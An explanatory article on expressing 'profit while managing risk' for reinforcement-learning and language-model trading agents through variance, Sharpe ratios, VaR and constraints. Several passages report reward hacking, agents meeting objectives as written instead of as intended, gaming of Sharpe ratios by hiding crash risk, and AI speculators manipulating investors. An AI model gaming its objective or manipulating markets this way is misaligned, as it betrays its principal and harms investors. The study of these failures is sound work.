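# Encoding "profit while managing risk" in reinforcement learning with risk measures and constraints

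## The instruction and how reinforcement learning states it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. When the reward is money, the agent learns to trade, lend or set prices for profit. People who assign such a task usually want something closer to "make a profit while managing risk", and someone must express that instruction mathematically before an agent can train on it. Researchers do this in two main ways. They can have the agent maximise a risk measure, a function that turns the whole spread of possible outcomes into one number and usually gives extra weight to the bad ones. Or they can keep average profit as the goal and limit a separately measured cost.

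Small (2026), in *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments*, reported that AI agents now manage real money. The professional traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, are warier and expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue. Many of these agents are language models that follow written instructions and were not trained from scratch to trade, but the phrase "profit while managing risk" causes the same trouble for them. Economists call the person or organisation that gives an agent its instruction the principal.

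### Three strategies for one quarter

Suppose a principal must pick one of three strategies for the coming quarter. Bonds pay a small, certain profit. A diversified book (a spread of different investments) either does well or loses a little. Selling crash insurance earns a steady premium but requires a large payout if the market collapses.

| Strategy | Profit for the quarter (millions) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
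| Bonds | +1 for certain | 1 |
| Diversified book | +8 or −4, with equal chance | 2 |
| Selling crash insurance | +4 with probability 0.97, −60 with probability 0.03 | 2.08 |

This principal wants the diversified book, since a loss of 4 million would hurt the business but not end it. Bonds come second because they are safe but earn too little. Insurance comes last because a loss of 60 million would end the business.

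### What the phrase leaves open

A human manager could not act on "managing risk" without asking for more detail. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, tells advisers and portfolio managers, including automated services, to ask what level of loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk (*Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, 2023). In the United States, FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a rule for brokers, lists the customer's time horizon, need for ready cash, other investments and risk tolerance among the things to find out. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, similarly expects a firm to write down its own risk appetite, which FSB (2013) defines as the total level and types of risk the firm will take on, within its capacity, to reach its objectives.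 The board asks for numerical limits, and for written descriptions where a risk is hard to measure.

Which of the three strategies fits the instruction depends on which losses count. The diversified book loses money in half of all quarters, while selling insurance loses money in only three out of a hundred. Selling insurance therefore suits a principal who meant "rarely lose money" but is a bad choice for one who meant "never lose a fortune".

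The period matters just as much. The chance of the 60 million loss is 3% over one quarter. If the principal sells the insurance for twenty quarters in a row, and the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.97²⁰, about 46%.

Someone other than the principal may bear the loss. Suppose the seller is a company with 20 million in capital whose owners have limited liability. After a crash, the owners lose their 20 million, and the people who bought the insurance are not paid the remaining 40 million. The owners' mean profit is 0.97 × 4 − 0.03 × 20 = 3.28 million, compared with 2.08 million if they bore the whole loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and reducing it at the largest institutions is one of the stated aims of the supervision that the FSB promotes. Losses can also fall on people who have no contract with the seller. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning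 Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who chase price movements.

The phrase also doesn't specify how much profit to give up for safety. Moving from insurance to the diversified book costs 0.08 million a quarter on average and removes the 60 million loss. Moving from the book to bonds costs 1 million and removes a 4 million loss. This principal gladly accepts the first cost and refuses the second, but nobody could have inferred that from the instruction. An agent told only to "avoid risk" can comply by doing nothing. *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of language-model trading agents, seems designed with this problem in mind. It supplements hard limits with softer client preferences, which discourage an agent from staying inactive merely to avoid a breach.

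When the principal leaves all this open, the designer often fills the gaps. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model that manages a million-dollar share portfolio, and it defines "conservative" with limits that software can enforce. A conservative portfolio holds at most 5% in any one company, at most 30 companies, and 10% in cash. An "aggressive" one can hold 25% in one company and at most 10 companies. These limits are reasonable, but the designers chose them. They restrict concentration, while a client may have been thinking of losses, and thirty shares can all fall together. OpenPM also accepts free-text descriptions, such as "a cautious retiree". If the software cannot interpret a description with confidence, it flags it and uses the "balanced" limits, which allow twice as much in one company as the conservative ones.

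A language model can also have its own risk preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios that differed in expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns spread around their average), with nothing in the prompt about how much risk to take. All twelve were risk-averse, but the strength of the aversion varied nearly fourfold, which is enough to reverse decisions. For example, under the quadratic formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted, if the choice is between an 8% return with a standard deviation of 15% and a 14% return with a standard deviation of 35%, the least averse model leans towards the 14% and the most averse towards the 8%.

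The experiment allowed only a one-token answer, without reasoning, and most of the models were small or older, so the exact figures may not hold for an agent that reasons before it answers. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) also found differences between models in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*. They gave three models a standard investor questionnaire, and GPT came out as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. Buchanan and Foster also showed that a principal can change a model's default risk aversion. They fine-tuned one small model towards two chosen levels, and its choices matched the targets closely, but this only helps a principal who already knows which level to ask for.

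### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning requires the problem to be stated in a standard form, the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, the actions open to the agent, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything relevant to what comes next. For a trading agent, the state might hold current prices, positions and cash. An action is a set of orders, and the reward is the profit or loss over the step.

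A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: for every state, it gives a probability to each action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward over that episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95 per quarter, a loss of 60 million twenty quarters from now counts as roughly 21.5 million in the sum. The same discount applies to profits. Choosing γ therefore already settles part of the question about periods, even if nobody was thinking about risk when they chose it.

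Markets are random, so the same policy will produce a different return each time it runs. A policy therefore gives the principal a distribution of returns, a list of possible totals with their probabilities. Standard reinforcement learning reduces that distribution to its mean, the expected return E(G), and searches for the policy with the highest mean. Distributional reinforcement learning methods estimate the whole distribution, but *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) points out that they typically still optimise the expected return.

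The choice among bonds, book and insurance is an MDP with one state, three actions and one step, so the return is the quarter's profit and discounting has no effect. The expected returns are the means in the table, so an agent that maximises expected profit sells crash insurance. Randomising among the actions would not raise expected profit, because any mixture earns a weighted average of 1, 2 and 2.08, which is highest with all the weight on insurance.

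The agent has correctly followed its objective, which is to maximise the mean. That objective suits someone who places many small, independent bets, because the gains and losses average out, but not someone whom a single bad quarter could ruin before later gains arrive. Researchers call an objective risk-neutral when it depends only on the mean, and *R2L* (2025) warns that such an objective can yield policies that do well on average but are highly unreliable in practice.

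### Two ways to put risk into the objective

The more direct fix is to replace the mean with a risk measure, usually written ρ, so that the agent looks for the policy with the best ρ(G). *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets the problem up this way, using costs instead of profits, and notes that choosing the expectation as ρ gives back the standard objective. The result depends on the choice of ρ. A very cautious measure would score each strategy by its worst possible outcome, which is +1 for bonds, −4 for the book and −60 for insurance. The agent would then avoid the insurance but buy bonds, which this principal did not want either. Less cautious measures from finance include value at risk (VaR), the loss exceeded only with a set probability, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a set share of the worst outcomes.

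The alternative leaves the mean alone and adds a constraint. Besides the reward, the designer defines a cost function, a second signal that records whatever harm or risk is to stay limited, and a threshold d for it. Writing C for the total discounted cost of an episode, the problem becomes:

maximise E(G) subject to E(C) ≤ d

This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Suppose the cost is 1 whenever a quarter's loss exceeds 10 million and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of zero. This constraint rules out insurance, and the diversified book has the highest mean of the remaining options. The principal gets the right answer, but only because the designer set the loss limit at 10 million. A limit of 3 million would have ruled out the diversified book too.

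Howard and Matheson studied a risk-sensitive version of the MDP in 1972, and Eitan Altman's 1999 work laid the foundations for the constrained version, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning today. In the risk-sensitive approach, the risk measure ρ determines how much profit makes up for extra danger, and a large enough gain can often do so. Under a constraint, the agent may not exceed the threshold, however large the profit, but it also gains nothing by staying further below the threshold than it must. A designer can combine the two approaches. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) places risk measures in both the objective and the constraints.

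### Three tests for a formulation

The agent optimises whatever signal the designer writes down, so the principal's intention influences the agent only as far as that signal captures it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, reports that agents with a fixed objective often satisfy the task as defined rather than as intended, and advises distrusting a new objective even after extensive experiments. This can happen without training on the flawed reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier language models with no training on the task scored well on the reward they could see and badly on safety objectives hidden from them.

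*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this idea formally. It compares a proxy, the reward the agent optimises, with the true reward, and calls the pair hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Expected profit is a hackable proxy for what this principal wants, because it ranks insurance above the diversified book, while the principal prefers the diversified book.

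The natural check on any formulation is therefore whether it ranks the strategies as the principal would, with the book first, then bonds, then insurance. A formulation that puts the book first but misorders the other two still does most of what is needed, at least while there are so few strategies to choose from.

A trading agent chooses among countless combinations of assets, sizes and timings, and whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are available. Without insurance in the table, expected profit is a good proxy because it ranks the book above bonds, as the principal does. Adding insurance back makes it fail. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is safe in their sense only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Their standard is strict, since a single reversed pair counts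 as a failure even if the agent is unlikely to reach those policies. A milder, practical test is whether the optimum of the formulation stays acceptable when an agent searches a large set of policies.

Experiments suggest that searching harder can lower the true reward when the proxy is flawed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings and varied the agents' capability. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability rose. One proxy rewarded high average speed on a motorway, although the designers wanted short journeys. Small models learned to merge cars smoothly from the slip road. Larger ones stopped the merging cars, which kept the main road fast but left those passengers stuck. The kinds of flaw they tested have counterparts in finance. A designer can give risk the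 wrong weight against profit, measure the wrong quantity (such as how often losses occur instead of how large they are), or measure the right quantity over too narrow a scope, such as one quarter or one account.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes brings about catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Their model assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy in it, which no trading system does. The result still explains why a formulation can look harmless with a weak agent and fail with a strong one.

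Training may not reach the optimum of the objective. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on inferior policies, and that a late improvement can suddenly change behaviour. Stopping short of the optimum can help when the objective is flawed. In the Atari game Riverraid, one of the four settings that Pan and colleagues used, more training on a flawed proxy raised the true reward for a while and then lowered it. When the objective is sound, stopping short only makes the result worse. An agent that practises selling crash insurance for twenty simulated quarters will, more often than not, never encounter the 60 million loss, and it may keep selling insurance even under an objective whose true optimum is the diversified book. Its behaviour looks exactly like that of an agent that has perfectly maximised expected profit, but it needs better training, whereas the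 other agent needs a different objective.

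## Penalising volatility with variance and the Sharpe ratio

An agent that maximises expected profit sells crash insurance because its objective ignores how widely profits spread around their mean. The traditional remedy in finance is to charge for the spread. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 weighed expected return against variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from the mean. The mean-variance objective turns that trade-off into one score:

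E(G) − λ Var(G)

Here λ is the profit the principal would give up to remove one unit of variance. With profits in millions, the variance is 0 for bonds, 36 for the diversified book and about 119 for crash insurance. At λ = 0.02 the scores are 1 for bonds, 1.28 for the book and −0.30 for insurance, which matches the principal's order. Any λ between about 0.009 and 0.028 gives the same order. Below that range insurance scores higher than bonds, and above it bonds score higher than the book. If profits are in thousands instead, λ must be a thousand times smaller to give the same order.

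A single episode's return has no variance, so the agent can keep a running average m of its past returns and score each episode as G − λ(G − m)², where G is the episode's return. If m is accurate and stays fixed during the update, increasing the average score moves the policy in the same direction as increasing the mean-variance objective. A common shortcut penalises the variance of recent step returns at every step, and *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) includes a reward of this kind among its baselines. This shortcut changes the objective. For example, a position that either gains 1 every day for a month or loses 1 every day for a month has no variance within the month, but its monthly result varies a great deal.

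### Variance punishes gains

Variance penalises a return above the mean as much as one equally far below it. Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The ticket has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, so with a penalty of 0.2 per unit of variance it scores 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8. Refusing the ticket scores 0, so the agent refuses it even though it cannot lose money by accepting.

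The problem is worse if the agent can take the ticket and throw away 8 of the 10 whenever it wins. The mean then falls to 0.2 and the variance to 0.36, which raises the score to 0.128. The score is highest when the agent keeps about 2.8 and destroys the rest. No principal, however cautious, could want this, because keeping the whole prize is at least as good in every outcome. A smaller penalty only moves the problem to larger prizes. At λ = 0.02, which ordered the three strategies correctly, the agent accepts this ticket but refuses one with a 10% chance of 60 million.

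### The Sharpe ratio as a reward

The Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966 to judge mutual funds, is the average return above the riskless interest rate divided by the standard deviation. Because it divides by the standard deviation instead of subtracting a penalty, there is no λ to choose. With a riskless rate of zero, the diversified book has a ratio of 2/6 = 0.33 and crash insurance 2.08/10.9 = 0.19, so the ratio ranks the two risky strategies correctly. It is undefined for bonds, whose certain profit gives 1/0, or 0/0 if bonds serve as the riskless benchmark.

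The ratio describes a whole record, while a trading agent needs feedback after each trade. In the late 1990s Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, supplied this with the differential Sharpe ratio. The agent keeps two moving averages, A for its returns and B for its squared returns. After each new return R it updates them:

A ← A + η(R − A) and B ← B + η(R² − B)

The small number η sets how quickly old returns fade. The reward is the rate at which the new return changes the Sharpe ratio, calculated with the values of A and B from before the update:

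D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

Moody and Saffell trained agents on monthly data to trade the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, retraining them each year on the previous twenty years. Over the test period from 1970 to 1994, with trading costs of 0.5%, a majority vote of the agents reached an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the index. The agents could only hold the index, bet against it or stay out of the market, with a fixed position size, so they could not sell options.

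In the running example, suppose the agent has held the diversified book for long enough that A = 2 and B = 40. A quarter with a profit of 8 million then earns a reward of D = +1, and a loss of 4 million earns −1. These rewards are sensible, but D peaks at R = B/A, which is 20 million here, and falls for larger profits. A profit of 40 million earns −0.19, so the agent learns to avoid it as if it were a loss.

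Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021) gave up the differential Sharpe ratio for this reason in *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading*. Their currency-trading agent instead maximised a quadratic utility, in effect the mean-variance objective, and earned a compound return of 9.3% after costs over a seven-year test. In the free-ticket example, this utility also has a peak, but at a different profit, which the designer can move by changing λ.

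### Selling insurance games a measured ratio

The book has a higher true Sharpe ratio than insurance, but an agent or the person supervising it can only estimate the ratio from past returns. The insurance seller's true ratio is 0.19, and no 20-quarter record gives an estimate close to that. About 54% of these records contain no crash. They show a profit of 4 million every quarter and no volatility, so their measured ratio is infinite. Another 34% contain exactly one crash and have a ratio of about 0.06. The remaining 12% contain at least two crashes and lose money.

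More training will not necessarily fix this problem, although it is partly due to too little data. Suppose a designer rewards the agent at the end of each 20-quarter episode with its measured Sharpe ratio, adding 0.1 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A crash-free episode of selling insurance then scores 4/0.1 = 40. Averaged over infinitely many episodes, including those with crashes, insurance scores about 22 and the diversified book about 0.34. An agent that sells insurance has therefore learned its objective correctly. The mistake is in the objective, which averages the ratios of short records instead of dividing the long-run mean by the long-run standard deviation.

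The differential version avoids an exact division by zero if its averages start at zero, but the same problem develops more slowly. With η = 0.1, twenty quiet quarters raise the ratio implied by A and B to about 2.7.

Finance researchers described this trick long before it became a concern with AI agents. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, simulated a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners using market prices from 1992 to 1999. Each month the fund sold put options on the S&P 500, which pay the buyer if the index falls by more than about 7%. The fund lost money in 6 of 96 months, compared with 36 for the index, and its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.94, compared with 0.98 for the index. Losses of 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September were a sign of the danger, but the fund still finished that year up 87.3%.

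Forbidding options would not be enough to stop an agent from doing this. Lo's second imaginary fund reproduces the payoff of a sold put by trading ordinary shares, buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises, so its positions look like those of an investor buying bargains.

Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, is a real counterpart to the imaginary funds. According to *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002), it boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998, which it apparently achieved in part by selling puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago, one of its investors, lost nearly 43 million dollars.

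Goetzmann and colleagues also derived the strategy with the highest true Sharpe ratio for a manager with no forecasting skill. For each possible state of the market, they compare the probability implied by prices with the actual probability. The best strategy earns least in the state where the implied probability most exceeds the actual one. In the running example, the seller receives 4 million and pays out 64 million in a crash, so the price implies a crash probability of 4/64, or 6.25%, while the actual probability is 3%. A strategy that maximises the Sharpe ratio therefore takes its losses in the crash. It also sells its largest gains, because they add to the standard deviation. In one of their calculations, selling call options, which gives up gains above a set price, raises an index's ratio from 0.63 to 0.73, and selling puts as well raises it to 0.74, a modest improvement compared with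 what a short, lucky record can produce.

Their other extreme case is an analyst who always knows which companies will beat others in the same industry. This analyst never has a losing year, yet a portfolio spread across all the industries has a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the size of the gains varies. Reducing every gain to the size of the smallest would make the ratio infinite.

A manager can also raise the expected Sharpe ratio by adjusting risk in response to past returns. Goetzmann and colleagues show that when the average return so far is negative, borrowing heavily to enlarge later bets raises the expected ratio for the whole period. After an unusually good start, the manager should aim for a lower return than the past average. An agent rewarded with its Sharpe ratio at the end of the year has the same incentive to gamble after early losses, if it can see its record to date.

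### Measures designed to resist manipulation

Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, observes that manipulation generally works by taking risks that variance does not reflect. Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that such gaming has a substantial effect on popular measures even when trading is expensive. They also derived conditions under which a manipulation-proof measure exists. It resembles an average of a power utility, a function that makes each further loss hurt more as wealth shrinks. Leaving out interest, its usual form is:

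Θ = ln(average of (1 + r)^(1−k)) / (1 − k)

Here r is the return in one period as a fraction of capital, and k sets the aversion to risk. If the principal has 100 million in capital and k = 3, Θ is 1.5% a quarter for the diversified book, 1.0% for bonds and −4.0% for insurance, which is the right order. Θ always rises when a return rises, so discarding money never improves the score.

Those figures use the true probabilities. On a record without a crash, insurance scores 3.9% and beats the book, because no formula can reflect a loss that is missing from its data. The measure does remove the infinite score, which makes a perfectly smooth record much less attractive.

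Using a sound measure also does not guarantee a good contract. According to *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, managers without any skill can game every pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even one that claws back bonuses or imposes penalties. This matters to a principal who rents a trading agent from a firm and pays with a share of the profits.

### A Sharpe-based reward in gas trading

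A reward can also resemble the Sharpe ratio without penalising risk. In *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) trained agents to trade Dutch gas futures on data from 2017 to 2022. An agent could hold up to ten contracts, long or short, and change its position by up to three contracts a day. Its daily reward was its position times the next price change, divided by the standard deviation of the last ten price changes.

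Hêche and colleagues ran four experiments with different training and test periods. They called a day risky if the agent held at least seven contracts while volatility was high. Each agent's risk score compared its risky days with those of a trader always at the ten-contract limit. The baseline, which did not use reinforcement learning, was a set of decision trees that predicted whether the price would rise or fall and ignored volatility in training. It made an average profit of 373 in the study's price units, with a risk score of 39.6%. The seven agents that maximised expected reward made between 563 and 882, but six of them had higher risk scores than the trees, up to 60.7%.

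Hêche and colleagues concluded that the Sharpe-based reward improved performance without making the agents risk-averse. They suspect that it worked as normalisation, since dividing by recent volatility puts calm and turbulent periods on a common scale, which makes learning easier. They report that their early attempts with plain profit as the reward did poorly, but give no figures. The evidence is fairly thin, since each test period covered less than 90 days, trades had no transaction costs, and results varied widely, with one agent making 1,274 in the first experiment and losing 4 in the last.

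However, the formula supports their reading. The reward is proportional to the position, so an agent that expects a price rise gets ten times as much expected reward from ten contracts as from one, however volatile the market. A variance penalty would be a hundred times as large for ten contracts as for one. When Hêche and colleagues trained agents to maximise CVaR instead, two of the three algorithms generally became more cautious, and usually made less profit as a result.

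### Composite rewards and their weights

Many designers now add several measures together. The reward in Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combines annual return, a penalty for downside deviation (which counts only losses), performance against a benchmark, and the Treynor ratio. The Treynor ratio divides return above the riskless rate by beta, the portfolio's sensitivity to the market. Penalising only losses solves the free-ticket problem. But the benchmark term also divides by beta, and Goetzmann and colleagues point out that a manager can make the Treynor ratio as large as desired by shrinking beta. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays well above zero. A crash-free record of selling insurance has a beta of zero and no downside deviation, so the added terms still don't capture the risk of a crash.

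Srivastava and colleagues intend their four weights to express the investor's preferences. They search a grid of possible weights and compare the resulting agents on historical data, but they report no final values. Even with a complete grid, someone would still have to decide which mixture of profit and risk is best, which the principal's instruction did not specify.

Duong and Huynh do publish their weights. Their agent trades a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and part of its reward penalises any increase in drawdown, the portfolio's fall from its previous peak. The weight on this penalty is 0.05 in normal conditions and at most 0.125 when investors expect high volatility. A 10% fall from the peak already lowers the agent's log return by about 0.105. The penalty subtracts a further 0.005 to 0.0125 from the reward, which increases the loss by only about 5 to 12%. Much of the agent's caution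 may instead come from a fixed rule that reduces exposure in bad markets and supplies 60% of every position.

Across five training runs, another algorithm with a profit-only reward had a better average Sharpe ratio and smaller drawdowns than Duong and Huynh's agent, but a lower total return. Whether their agent's extra return was worth its deeper drawdowns depends on how much drawdown the principal would accept for each extra unit of profit, and the weight of 0.05 is only the designers' guess at that amount.

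## Limiting the probability of a loss with value at risk

A principal who can't say how much profit a unit of variance or drawdown is worth may still be able to say "I accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than 10 million this quarter". Value at risk (VaR) expresses instructions of this kind. It requires a period and a tail level α, but no exchange rate between profit and risk. A position's VaR is the smallest loss ℓ that the position exceeds with probability α or less:

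VaR = min{ℓ : P(loss > ℓ) ≤ α}

A negative VaR is a profit. Keeping VaR at or below some amount L limits the probability of a loss above L to at most α, and the two conditions are equivalent. The earlier constraint, with a cost of 1 for any quarterly loss above 10 million and a threshold of zero, was such a limit with α = 0.

The table gives the VaR of the three strategies from the running example, in millions, along with two larger insurance positions.

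| Position | Mean profit | 5% VaR | 1% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Diversified book | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Selling crash insurance | 2.08 | −4 | 60 |
| Two independent insurance books | 4.16 | 56 | 56 |
| One insurance book at double size | 4.16 | −8 | 120 |

The crash has a 3% probability, so it falls entirely within the 5% of outcomes that the 5% VaR excludes. An agent that minimises this VaR ranks insurance first, bonds second and the diversified book last, the reverse of the principal's order. If the agent instead maximises expected profit subject to a 5% VaR of at most 10 million, all three strategies are allowed and it sells insurance. Tightening the limit to 3 million is worse, because it rules out the diversified book but still allows insurance.

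At a tail level of 1%, a VaR limit of 10 million rules out insurance, so the agent picks the book. VaR can therefore express what this principal meant, but only if whoever sets the tail level already knows that the crash has a probability above 1%.

### Merging two positions

Suppose the principal runs two insurance books that depend on independent crashes, perhaps in different markets. With probability 0.97² = 94.1%, neither crash occurs and the principal makes 8 million. With probability 5.8%, exactly one occurs and the principal loses 56 million, and with probability 0.09%, both occur and the principal loses 120 million. The chance of at least one crash is 5.9%, above the 5% tail level, so the 5% VaR of the two books together is a loss of 56 million, although for each book alone it is a profit of 4 million.

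If the principal instead puts everything into one market by doubling a single book, the mean profit stays at 4.16 million, but the chance of losing 120 million rises from 0.09% to 3%. Almost anyone would call that more dangerous, yet the 5% VaR improves from a loss of 56 million to a profit of 8 million. A VaR limit can therefore give an agent a reason to concentrate its bets.

Artzner and colleagues objected to VaR in 1999 because it is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a merged position can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. They made subadditivity one of their conditions for a coherent risk measure. If an organisation gives each of its trading agents a separate VaR limit, every agent may comply while the organisation as a whole is far over its overall limit.

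The same arithmetic applies over multiple periods. Selling one insurance book for two independent quarters also gives a 5.9% chance of at least one crash. Its 5% VaR is therefore a loss of 56 million over two quarters, compared with a profit of 4 million over one.

### How an investor responds to a VaR limit

In these examples the agent only picks from a short list. An agent that trades continuously can shape its whole distribution of outcomes to fit the limit. In 2001 Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what the best response would be for an investor who trades shares and a riskless bond up to a fixed date. They assumed a complete market, in which trading can reproduce any pattern of payoffs. The investor in effect buys a final wealth W for each possible state of the world, and solves this problem:

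maximise E[u(W)] subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

Here u is a utility function that gives less value to each extra unit of wealth, and W₀ is the starting wealth. The VaR limit requires wealth to end at or above a floor F with probability at least 1 − α. The quantity ξ is today's price of one unit of money paid in a given state, divided by that state's probability. It is high in bad states, when money is scarce and many people want protection.

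A made-up market with three states illustrates the solution. An investor has 100 million, and the quarter ends in a boom (67%), a slump (30%) or a crash (3%). A payout of one million in only one of these states costs 0.5625 million today for the boom, 0.375 million for the slump and 0.0625 million for the crash. The crash has the same probability and price as in the insurance example. Dividing each price by the state's probability gives a ξ of 0.84 for the boom, 1.25 for the slump and 2.08 for the crash.

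With a logarithmic utility and no risk limit, the investor spends on each state in proportion to its probability: 67 million on the boom, 30 million on the slump and 3 million on the crash. The value-at-risk limit sets a floor of 90 million and a tail level of 5%. The table shows final wealth in millions, with two stricter rules for comparison.

| Rule | Boom | Slump | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 119.1 | 80 | 48 |
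| 5% VaR limit | 112.7 | 90 | 45.4 |
| Limit on expected losses | 109.6 | 90 | 74 |
| Floor guaranteed in every state | 107.8 | 90 | 90 |

Under the VaR limit, the investor raises wealth in the slump to exactly the floor and leaves the crash uninsured. The general solution has the same three regions. In good states, where ξ is low, wealth is above the floor and follows the same kind of rule as without a limit. In intermediate states, the investor buys enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, wealth drops abruptly to an uninsured level.

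The investor leaves the worst states uninsured because every percentage point of probability counts equally toward the limit, but protection costs more per point in some states than in others. Starting from the portfolio without a limit, raising wealth to 90 million in the slump costs 3.75 million and removes 30 percentage points of probability of ending below the floor, or 0.125 million per point. Doing the same in the crash costs about 2.6 million and removes three points, or 0.875 million per point, so the investor saves most by leaving the crash uninsured. Basak and Shapiro found that the choice of uninsured states doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or risk aversion.

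Large losses grow because the investor has to pay for the insurance for intermediate states. Starting wealth is fixed, so the investor has less to spend on every other state, including the crash. In the example, limiting value at risk reduces the probability of ending below the floor from 33% to 3%, but it also reduces wealth in the crash from 48 to 45.4 million. Basak and Shapiro proved that expected losses in the worst states also grow under a standard family of utility functions, with a constant interest rate and a constant reward for bearing market risk.

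They also showed that the investor's final wealth equals the value of a fully insured portfolio plus a sold option that costs the seller money only in the worst states. A VaR limit thus leads an investor who can trade only shares and bonds to create and sell something very like crash insurance.

To produce this result, the investor at first sells shares as the market worsens. Near the border of the worst states, however, the investor buys more shares than someone without a limit would, hoping that a recovery will lift wealth back to the floor. The investor gives up the extra position once a recovery looks too unlikely.

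### Limiting expected losses instead

Basak and Shapiro traced these problems to the fact that VaR limits how often losses occur and not how large they are. Their alternative limits the present value of the shortfall below the floor:

E[ξ × max(F − W, 0)] ≤ ε

Every extra million lost below the floor now uses up more of the allowance ε. In the three-state market, an allowance of 1 million lets crash wealth fall 16 million below the floor, since 16 × 0.0625 = 1. The investor therefore ends a crash with 74 million instead of 45.4 million, in exchange for about 3 million less in a boom. The largest losses still occur in the worst states, where insurance costs most, but they are smaller than without a limit. In the standard case, the investor also never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than someone without a limit.

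In Basak and Shapiro's model, a VaR limit protects poorly against disaster, though it is only slightly worse than having no limit. They calculated losses in the worst states for several levels of risk aversion, several tail levels, and horizons of up to a year. Losses under the VaR limit ranged from 1% larger than under the expected-loss limit to 16 times as large, but were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit.

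The alternative can also rule out the wrong strategy in the running example. With the floor at zero profit and ordinary probabilities, the expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2 million for the diversified book and 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 million for insurance, so a limit of 1.9 million would exclude the book and allow insurance. Weighting by market prices, as Basak and Shapiro do, reverses the order. The insurance premium implies a crash probability of 6.25%, which raises the expected loss from insurance to 3.75 million. If the book costs nothing to enter, its possible gain of 8 million and loss of 4 million imply a loss probability of two thirds and an expected loss of about 2.7 million. A limit of 3 million then allows the book and excludes insurance. Without market prices, the designer could instead move the floor to a loss of 10 million, which the book never reaches.

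### Later models

Economists disagree about how general the result is. *Portfolio choices and VaR constraint with a defaultable asset* (Barucci and Cosso, 2011) describes the literature as inconclusive because the effect of a VaR limit depends on how prices move and how the limit is defined.

The main dispute is over when the limit is checked. Basak and Shapiro's investor faces one limit, set at the start and applied to wealth at the end, whereas financial institutions recalculate VaR every day or week. Barucci and Cosso report that Cuoco and colleagues (2008) modelled a limit that applies continuously, calculating VaR as if the current portfolio stayed fixed for a short period. Under the usual assumption that share prices are lognormal with constant volatility, this limit made investors take less risk and reduced their expected losses. Basak and Shapiro had said that their solution keeps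 its structure when the limit applies repeatedly, but they did not publish the details.

The fixed portfolio probably explains much of the difference. If the only risky asset is an ordinary share and the calculation assumes no later trades, VaR over the next few days depends on how much of the share the investor holds. The limit then caps the position size, which is how Barucci and Cosso write it in their model. This offers little reassurance about an agent that can sell options. The losses from selling crash insurance are already concentrated in the tail, so the position's 5% VaR shows a profit at every recalculation as long as the chance of a crash in the period stays below 5%.

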